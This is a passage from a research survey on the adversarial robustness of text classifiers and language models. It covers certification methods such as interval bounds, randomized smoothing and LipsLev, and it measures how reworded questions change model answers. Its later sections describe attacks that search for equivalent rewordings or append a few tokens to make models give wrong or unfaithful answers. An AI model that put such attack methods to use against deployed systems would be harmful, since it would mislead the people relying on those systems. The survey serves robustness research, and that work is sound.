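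Ordinary networks produce ranges too wide for a proof, so Jia and colleagues trained theirs to keep the ranges narrow. Training minimised a weighted sum of the usual loss and the highest loss that the boxes allowed, starting with shrunken boxes and gradually enlarging them. The network also learned to rearrange its embeddings so that similar words fitted into a tighter box. Without this rearrangement, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that a model provably labels correctly under every permitted change.

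The table shows results for convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The attack is a genetic algorithm based on that of Alzantot and colleagues.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With boxes | 75.0% | 74.2% |

True robust accuracy lies between the two figures in each row. These figures are within a percentage point of each other for the network trained with boxes, but are 0.3% and 35.2% for the one trained on randomly altered reviews. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. Training with boxes lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

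The proof assumes that every permitted version of a review keeps the correct label. Jia and colleagues relied on earlier human ratings of texts made with similar lists, but ratings that Morris and colleagues collected later suggest that such texts often lose the original meaning. When Jia and colleagues grouped all words linked by chains of neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words fell into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore define the permitted replacements relative to the original text and do not let an attacker replace the same word twice.

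Later work keeps the same assumption. *S-GBT* (2026) defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a fixed Euclidean distance in an embedding space. Whether such a list is safe depends on the embeddings, as the neighbours of "good" showed.

Depth is also a limit, because each layer can widen the ranges. If each of 12 layers doubled their width, the final range would be 4,096 times as wide as the original. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds grow exponentially with depth and gave no usable result for BERT. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the recurrent network had a certified accuracy of 63.0%, lower than the convolutional network's, perhaps because the bounds loosen with each word.

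That ordering may not hold in general. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) trained seven kinds of network on IMDB with synonym boxes, including Mamba, a recent design that updates a stored state as it reads. At least one network with a stored state certified more than the convolutional network did.

### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and outputs the most common label. A small edit to the text leaves most of the possible copies unchanged, so it can shift the vote only slightly. The proof uses only the votes, so it doesn't require following values through the network, and the underlying classifier can have any design.

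*SAFER* (2020) applies this to synonyms by randomly replacing words with similar ones. It proves that swapping words for synonyms can change any label's share of the vote by at most q, which can be computed from the lists. If one label gets 80% of the vote and q is 0.25, that label still has at least 55% after any permitted change, and every other label has at most 45%. The random replacements can remove useful information. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, SAFER gained some robustness, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% because its replacements connect many unrelated words.

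To cover insertions and deletions as well, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, alter the copies only by deleting elements. Each word, or each byte of a computer file, disappears with probability p. Let μ be the share of copies that vote for the winning label, and suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability pʳ, random deletion removes all r of the new words, and the copy is then one that the original text could equally have produced. Only the remaining share of copies, 1 − pʳ, can vote differently, so

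new share of the vote ≥ μ − (1 − pʳ)

The label is safe as long as the right-hand side is at least one half. The largest such r is the certified radius:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log p⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the label keeps at least 54% of the vote after five edits but possibly only 48% after six, so the radius is 5. A longer argument, which uses the longest sequence of elements that two texts share, proves the same bound for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. An attacker who can make only one kind of edit has less power. In the same example, the label would survive any six insertions or any 21 deletions.

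The deletion rate p limits the certified radius even when the classifier gives every copy the same label. Certifying one edit requires a p of at least 0.5, and certifying two requires at least 0.71. At p = 0.9 the limit is six edits, but a 20-word sentence keeps only two words on average. The method therefore works best on long, repetitive inputs.

Huang and colleagues tested it on malware detection, where the inputs are files of many thousands of bytes. Deleting 99.5% of the bytes reduced a detector's accuracy only from 98.9% to 96.5%. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, close to the maximum of 138. At a radius of 128 bytes, certified accuracy was 91%. They could also favour one label by changing the share of the vote it needs. This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy, but reduced protection for harmless files, which people have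 little reason to disguise.

### Why the guarantee is probabilistic

A review of 231 words has 2²³¹ possible shortened copies, too many to count every vote. The method therefore estimates μ from a random sample and uses a value that is probably below the true share. If all 4,000 sampled copies receive the same label, the true share is at least 99.93% with 95% confidence. This leaves at most a 5% chance that the sample leads to an overestimate of μ, which could produce a false certificate. A larger sample can reduce this risk but cannot remove it. The certificate applies to the voting procedure, not to the original classifier on its own.

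Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, adapted the method to texts of varying length. Their deletion rate rises with length, so a long text and a medium one keep roughly the same number of words. If the method keeps about 23 words, a 231-word review has a deletion rate of 90% and a ceiling of six replaced words, while a 1,000-word review has a rate of 97.7% and a ceiling of 29.

They tested this with RoBERTa, a transformer, on film and restaurant reviews, spam and unreliable news. Compared with methods that use a fixed rate, the average certified radius rose by more than 50%, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most two percentage points. The median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by a factor of up to 10³⁰. This number grows much faster than the radius because each additional word edit multiplies the number of possible texts by more than the size of the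 vocabulary. Each certificate required 5,000 runs of the model, 1,000 to choose the label and 4,000 to estimate the vote.

### LipsLev: one bound per layer

Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed LipsLev to certify a classifier in a single run of the model, without sampling. The method bounds how much one character edit can change the classifier's scores. It extends Hein and Andriushchenko's argument from images to text. In that argument, the margin divided by the steepest slope gives a safe distance.

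Levenshtein distance can compare two texts, but a network turns each text into a sequence of real vectors. LipsLev compares these sequences with the ERP distance, which weights each edit by its size. Inserting or deleting a vector a adds ‖a‖, replacing a with b adds ‖a − b‖, and the distance is the smallest total that turns one sequence into the other. With single numbers in place of vectors, the distance from (2, 5) to (2, 1, 5) is 1, because inserting the 1 adds 1. For one-hot vectors and the ℓ∞ norm, every edit adds 1, so the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

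The next step is to find the most that each layer can multiply this distance by, which is its Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general rule that when one function feeds into another, the product of their constants is an upper bound on the constant of the combined function. The table applies this rule to a classifier with one convolutional layer, using invented values.

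| Layer | Greatest factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | length of the longest embedding, or the greatest distance between two embeddings if that is larger | 2 |
| Convolution | sum of the sizes of the filter's weights at each place in its window | 2.5 |
| ReLU | 1 | 1 |
| Sum over all positions | 1 | 1 |
| Final weights | size of the difference between two labels' weights, in the dual norm | 0.2 |

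The product, G, is 2 × 2.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 1, so one edit can reduce the margin, which is the correct label's lead over the other label, by at most 1. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. With a margin of 2.6, the radius is 2. After two edits the margin is still at least 0.6, but a third could reduce it to −0.4. With more than two labels, the method calculates a radius for each wrong label and takes the smallest.

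Ordinary training makes G far too large for certification. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, an ordinarily trained network had an accuracy of 87.2% and a G of 129. Certifying a sentence against one edit would have required a margin of at least 129, and no sentence was certified. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its own factor throughout training, which keeps G at or below 1, so the network has to learn large margins within that limit. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell to 66.6%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the more common label.

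For each dataset, the next table shows the results for the version of the network with the highest certified accuracy at distance 1. The exact figures come from testing every neighbour. The attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at distance 2.

| Texts | Unaltered | Exact, distance 1 | LipsLev, distance 1 | Attack, distance 2 | LipsLev, distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
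| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |

On AG-News, LipsLev certified 38.80% of items at distance 1, although 62.07% were robust. The gap arises because G combines the worst case at every layer. The Fake-News results are much closer to the exact ones, but they come from only 50 articles. Longer texts were easier to certify, with certified AG-News items averaging 259 characters and the others 228.

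LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds or less for most texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe it as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than the alternatives, but their reported run times show that it was about 900 to 165,000 times faster, or three to five orders of magnitude.

### A gap in the LipsLev proof

The factor for the convolutional layer is correct for replacements but not always for insertions and deletions. Replacing a character changes one vector in each window that contains it. Inserting a character also shifts all the later ones, so a window that spans the insertion can have several vectors in new positions. The published proof does not account for this when it combines the positions in the window.

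Two characters are enough for a counterexample. Suppose "a" has the embedding 1, "b" has the embedding −1, and a filter has a ten-character window with the weights (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1). In a long text that alternates "ababab…", the filter's response is zero in every window away from the ends. Inserting an extra "a" after an "a" in the middle produces positive responses of 10, 6, 6, 2 and 2. These add up to 26, which exceeds the rule's limit of 20, the product of the embedding factor of 2 and the convolution factor of 10.

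The networks for AG-News, Fake-News and IMDB used windows of ten characters, so their certificates lack a valid proof for insertions and deletions. The certificates may still be correct. The exact robust accuracy at distance 1 was higher than LipsLev's figure on every dataset, as it should be if they are correct, although comparing totals could miss individual errors. A larger convolution factor would repair the proof but reduce the certified radii.

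Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared LipsLev with the deletion method of *RS-Del*. At distance 1, LipsLev certified 38.80% of AG-News items and the deletion method certified 4.60%, but the deletion method certified more SST-2 sentences. Both were tested on networks trained for LipsLev. Huang and colleagues recommend training on shortened copies because smoothing generally works poorly otherwise, so the results probably understate what RS-Del can do.

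### Transformers and language models

LipsLev covers only convolutional networks, and in the experiments adding layers lowered both ordinary and certified accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles to extending it to transformers. A tokenizer can turn one changed character into several changed tokens. Transformers that read single characters perform poorly on some tasks. Finally, self-attention, which combines information from different tokens, can magnify a change without limit.

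Some researchers replace the boxes with shapes that fit the possible values more tightly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 that did this for transformers under synonym replacement. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) continues the effort to tighten such bounds.

Recent work on larger models tends to use voting, which needs only the model's answers. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models used as classifiers, and *CertMoE* (2026) certifies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some of their parts. Both measure an edit by the number of tokens replaced, and neither covers insertions or deletions. CertMoE masks a fixed share of the tokens instead of deleting them. If 18 of a text's 20 tokens are masked at random in each copy, a single replaced token is hidden in 90% of the copies, and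 two replaced tokens are both hidden in about 81%.

Running a large model thousands of times for one certificate takes a lot of computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes that need less, including one for insertions into text that builds on the deletion method. Their guarantees are marginal, meaning they limit the error rate across many inputs rather than covering each input separately. That may be enough to judge a system's overall reliability, but it is weaker evidence about any one text.

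### When a certificate guarantees a wrong answer

If a classifier is certified stable under one-character edits to "he is now guilty", it must give "he is not guilty" the same label. This is desirable if the classifier sorts news by topic, since both sentences are about a court case. If it reports verdicts, it must get one of the two sentences wrong. Huang and colleagues make the same point with "He likes cat", which differs by one word from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat".

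Certified accuracy does not measure these errors. In one of Abad Rocamora and colleagues' experiments on SST-2, a strong penalty on G produced a nearly constant classifier. Its certified accuracy was 55.7%, about three times the best LipsLev result on those sentences, but it was of no practical use because it classified only 56.2% of unaltered sentences correctly.

A useful classifier cannot have a certificate for every text. Single-character edits lead from "bad" to "gad", "god" and "good". If each of these words had a certificate against one-character edits, all four would have the same label. A classifier that separates "bad" from "good" must therefore change its label between two neighboring words, and neither of those words can have a certificate. The change can fall between "gad" and "god", which express no opinion. But "he is not guilty" and "he is now guilty" differ by one character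 and need different labels, so a correct verdict classifier has a certified radius of zero at both.

An edit-distance certificate is most useful when one edit is unlikely to change the correct answer, as with the topic of a news story or the overall opinion in a long review. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A good synonym list would exclude changing "not" to "now", but a certificate based on that list doesn't protect against misspellings.

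## Does the definition still apply when the model writes text instead of choosing a label?

Researchers can extend the smallest-change definition to generated text if they have an original input to compare with and a way to tell whether the output's meaning has changed. Translation and factual questions often meet both conditions. A prompt written from scratch fails the first because it has no original to measure a distance from.

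A classifier's output is a label, so it is clear when the output has changed. A model that writes text has countless possible outputs, and almost any edit to the input may alter a few words of the answer. If every altered word counted as a changed output, "Paris" and "It is Paris" would be different answers, and the minimal adversarial distance of most inputs would be a single edit. Researchers therefore need to measure changes in meaning in the output as well as in the input.

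### Comparing the damage to input and output

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed a criterion for translation. An attack succeeds only if it destroys more meaning in the output than in the input. Let s_src be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1, and let s_tgt be the similarity between a translation and a reference translation. The relative loss in the output is

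d_tgt = (s_tgt(y, y_M) − s_tgt(y, ŷ_M)) / s_tgt(y, y_M)

where y is the reference, y_M is the model's translation of the original sentence and ŷ_M is its translation of the altered one. If the new translation scores at least as well as the old one, d_tgt is zero. The attack's score is

S = s_src + d_tgt

and the attack succeeds if S is above 1. The input has lost 1 − s_src, so S > 1 means that the output has lost more than the input.

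In one example, an attack misspelled three words of a French sentence about lawsuits, which left a source similarity of 0.81. The model had translated the original as "They direct it directly by engaging more cases", but its whole output for the misspelled version was "de plus". The output loss was 0.84, compared with 0.19 for the input, so S = 0.81 + 0.84 = 1.65.

The threshold of 1 makes sense if the similarity scores measure meaning. When an edit changes what a sentence says and the model translates the new sentence correctly, both losses should be about equal, so S should be about 1. But Michel and colleagues used chrF, which compares short runs of characters. Suppose a model correctly translates "he is not guilty" as "il n'est pas coupable" and "he is now guilty" as "il est maintenant coupable". The edit changes one letter of the English but much more of the French. With the first translation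 as the reference, chrF gives a source similarity of about 0.63 and an output loss of about 0.57. S is therefore 1.2, and the correct translation counts as a successful attack.

The opposite error appears in one of the paper's examples. After an attack swapped letters in "C'était en Juillet 1969", the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969" and lost the month. The measured loss was zero because the reference also began with "This is", and the source similarity was only 0.54. The attack therefore counted as a failure, although a French reader would still understand the altered sentence.

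Michel and colleagues chose chrF because it agreed best with human ratings of similarity, with a correlation of 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English. BLEU and METEOR, two common measures of translation quality, did worse in both languages. Michel and colleagues also recommend reporting both parts of S, which is sensible because an attack that destroys 60% of the input's meaning and 61% of the output's would pass too.

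The next table shows their averages for a recurrent network translating French into English, after an attack replaced three words.

| Permitted replacements | Source similarity | Output loss | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Ten nearest words by embedding | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Unrestricted replacements damaged the output most, but they damaged the input by the same amount. Swapping letters was the only method with an average above 1 for every language and model tested. It also worked better for training. A model trained only on sentences with swapped letters translated ordinary French about as well as before, while training only on unrestricted replacements reduced chrF from 55.7 to 53.4. The second model was learning to give the original translation for sentences whose meaning had changed.

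Newer translation systems handle misspellings much better than older ones. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, swapped adjacent letters in a growing share of the words and measured translation quality with the COMET score. On clean French text, a conventional translation model scored 89.2 and GPT-3.5 scored 89.5. They estimated that swapping letters in every word would lower the conventional model's score by 66 points and GPT-3.5's by about 6. The swaps were random, so searching for the most harmful ones might lower the scores further.

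### When one prompt gives several answers

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so two answers can differ even if the prompt stays the same. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore compare sets of answers:

1. Sample several answers to the original prompt and the same number to the altered one.
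2. Use embeddings to measure how similar the original answers are to one another, and how similar they are to the new ones.
3. Calculate how much these two collections of similarity scores differ.
4. Shuffle all the answers between the two groups many times, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

If 9 of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999) = 0.01, which is strong evidence that the edit affected the answers. Because the test compares embeddings, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should count as nearly the same answer.

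Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 a healthcare question and told it to act in various roles. None of four medical roles changed its answers significantly, but three of four unrelated ones did, including a comedian and a child. A request for a comedian's answer should get a different reply, so these changes are not errors. The test detects only whether the meaning shifted, and someone still has to decide whether a shift was appropriate. In another experiment, the researchers decided in advance that the medical recommendation should change if a patient's cholesterol level put them in a different risk group, but not if only their name changed.

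### What the attacker is free to do

Measuring a distance also requires an original input to measure from. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* distinguishes five kinds of freedom an attacker may have, and only two of them start from an input the attacker did not choose.

| What the attacker may do | Starts from a given input? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Make a change nobody can detect | yes | replacing a letter with an identical-looking one |
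| Make any change that preserves the content | yes | cropping an illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Write any input that seems genuine | no | hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
| Write any input that carries certain content | no | sending an advertisement past a spam filter |
| Write any input at all | no | unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

Distance from the original is most useful when a change must be undetectable, because a small enough change is invisible. When a change must preserve content, distance is useful only if it measures how much the content has changed. Viewers of the boxing match will accept a cropped picture or a large border, although either can produce a huge ℓ2 distance.

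In the other three cases, there is no given input to stay close to. A spammer may still have a preferred message, and Lowd and Meek measured how far other messages are from it. That distance shows how much the spammer has to compromise, but not whether the correct label has stayed the same.

For an image classifier, the correct answer depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct answer, so it is not an attack, and a limit on distance helps to exclude it. Prompts written from scratch to defeat a model's safeguards belong in the last row of the table. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that no distance limit is meaningful for these prompts, because a model should not produce harmful output for any input.

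### The same question in other words

Closeness to an original still matters for factual questions, because a model should give the same answer however someone words the question. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, adapted the fixed-budget problem for images to this case. They replaced the limit on distance with a yes-or-no test of equivalence:

maximise log P(y\* | x) subject to E(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ C

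Here x₀ is the original question, x is the new wording and y\* is a wrong answer. E is 1 if the two questions are equivalent, and C is the set of coherent questions. The new wording can be much longer than the original and share few words with it, so this is no longer a search for the smallest change.

Liang and colleagues require equivalence because very similar questions can have different answers. "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" has the answer 12, but the same question about 24 = 3p has the answer 8. An equivalent version of the first question would be "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" To count as equivalent, two questions must imply each other and have the same meaning and correct answer, with no essential information added or left out.

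The test used 347 multiple-choice questions for which every target model had given the correct option the highest probability. One language model generated new wordings, and another rejected any it classified as not equivalent. An attack succeeded if at least one of 30 attempts produced both a wrong choice and a false or unfaithful explanation.

| Model | Original wording | Best wording found |
|---|---|---|
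| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

Repeated sampling needs a baseline, as the first column shows. Asking Llama-3-8B each original question 30 times produced at least one such error on 63.5% of the questions, so the new wording added only 18 percentage points.

Some of the new wordings probably changed the question. Liang and colleagues report no equivalence errors, but they measured these errors with the same model that had filtered the wordings. Two people checked the model's judgements, and one agreed with only 77% of the pairs it had accepted, the other with only 68%. It never rejected a pair that either person considered equivalent, so its only mistakes were accepting pairs that were not equivalent, which helps an attack.

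### Questions about a supplied text

Sharma and colleagues applied a similar test to models that answer questions from a supplied passage. They say a model is unfaithful, or "hallucinates", if its answer does not follow from the passage. They changed only the question. Every final question had to pass the two-way implication test described earlier, though some searches used a similarity threshold, which takes less compute, for intermediate steps.

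The tests covered five open models and five commercial ones, with 100 examples from each of three datasets. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the results. The table shows how often an equivalent question made a previously faithful answer unfaithful. The equivalent questions came from a version of the search in *SECA* that needs only the model's answers.

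| Model | Financial documents | General topics | Deliberately false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

GPT-5-mini had the highest rate, on the false passages, where its share of faithful answers fell from 72% to 22%. These passages contradict common knowledge to test whether a model relies on the text it is given. If a new wording led the model to answer from its own knowledge, the answer counted as unfaithful even if it was true. The other two columns are therefore better evidence about false answers.

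Refusals and claims that the passage did not contain enough information made up 22.7% of the failures this search caused on the commercial models, while faulty reasoning appeared in 28.7%. A needless refusal is still a failure, but it is usually less harmful than an invented fact.

The number of edits was a poor predictor of how often an attack succeeded. On the open models, replacing individual words with similar ones succeeded on at most 27.3% of the questions in any test, while rewriting the whole question succeeded on up to 60.7%. But adding at most three tokens to the end of an otherwise unchanged question succeeded on up to 81.5%. Sharma and colleagues do not consider the added-token method strictly comparable with the others. They mainly tested smaller models that do not reason at length, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

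### Ordinary rewordings

An attack searches for the worst wording, but people reword questions without trying to cause errors. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of ordinary rewordings on 13 models, again without random sampling. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. The possible grades for an answer are "correct" and "incorrect", plus "not attempted" on the two factual tests.

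| Test | Correct, original wording | Correct, average of all wordings | Questions whose grade depends on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, factual questions | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

Average accuracy hides much of the instability because gains and losses cancel out. If a new wording makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, accuracy stays the same even though 20 answers have changed.

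The share of questions answered correctly in every wording is a form of robust accuracy, with a set of rewordings in place of a perturbation budget. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the table implies that this share is between 79% and 85%. The grade varied for 15% of the questions, so the share is at most 85%. The model answered 94% correctly in the original wording, and at most 15% of all questions could have changed from correct to incorrect in another wording, so the share is at least 79%. Testing more equivalent wordings could lower it further.

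Qwen-3 1.7B answered only 1.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, yet its grade depended on the wording for 47.2% of them. This instability must mostly have come from the model switching between giving a wrong answer and giving none.

Imperfect rewordings could also explain part of the effect. People agreed that the reworded question asked exactly the same thing in 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs. If 4% of rewordings changed the question, about 18% of sets with five rewordings would contain at least one that did. But not every such change would alter the answer, and Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step were more consistent, but the problem remained.

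Memorisation is another possible cause. If a test question was in the training data, the model may be matching its wording rather than drawing on knowledge of the subject. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests for this by comparing six models' accuracy on original questions, paraphrases and versions that describe key subjects without naming them.

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write equivalent questions that cause a target model to make errors. They counted only questions that the target model had first answered correctly. The table gives the error rates on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions.

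| Model answering | One rewording | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% |

GPT-5 was much more stable than the other models, and its error rate for five rewordings was lower on two other sets of questions, at 17.6% and 14.6%. If each rewording had an independent 9.9% chance of causing an error, at least one of five would cause an error about 41% of the time. The observed rate was 26%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions. The figures may be too high for every model, because a language model judged whether the rewordings were equivalent, and the training could reward rewordings it wrongly accepted.

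The scoring method can also exaggerate sensitivity. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave models the same questions with 12 sets of instructions and answer formats. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under a rigid scoring rule, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

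Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Their conclusion is convincing for average accuracy, but individual answers were less stable. People checked the answers to 300 questions from six tests, and for 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some of the 12 sets of instructions and wrong under others.
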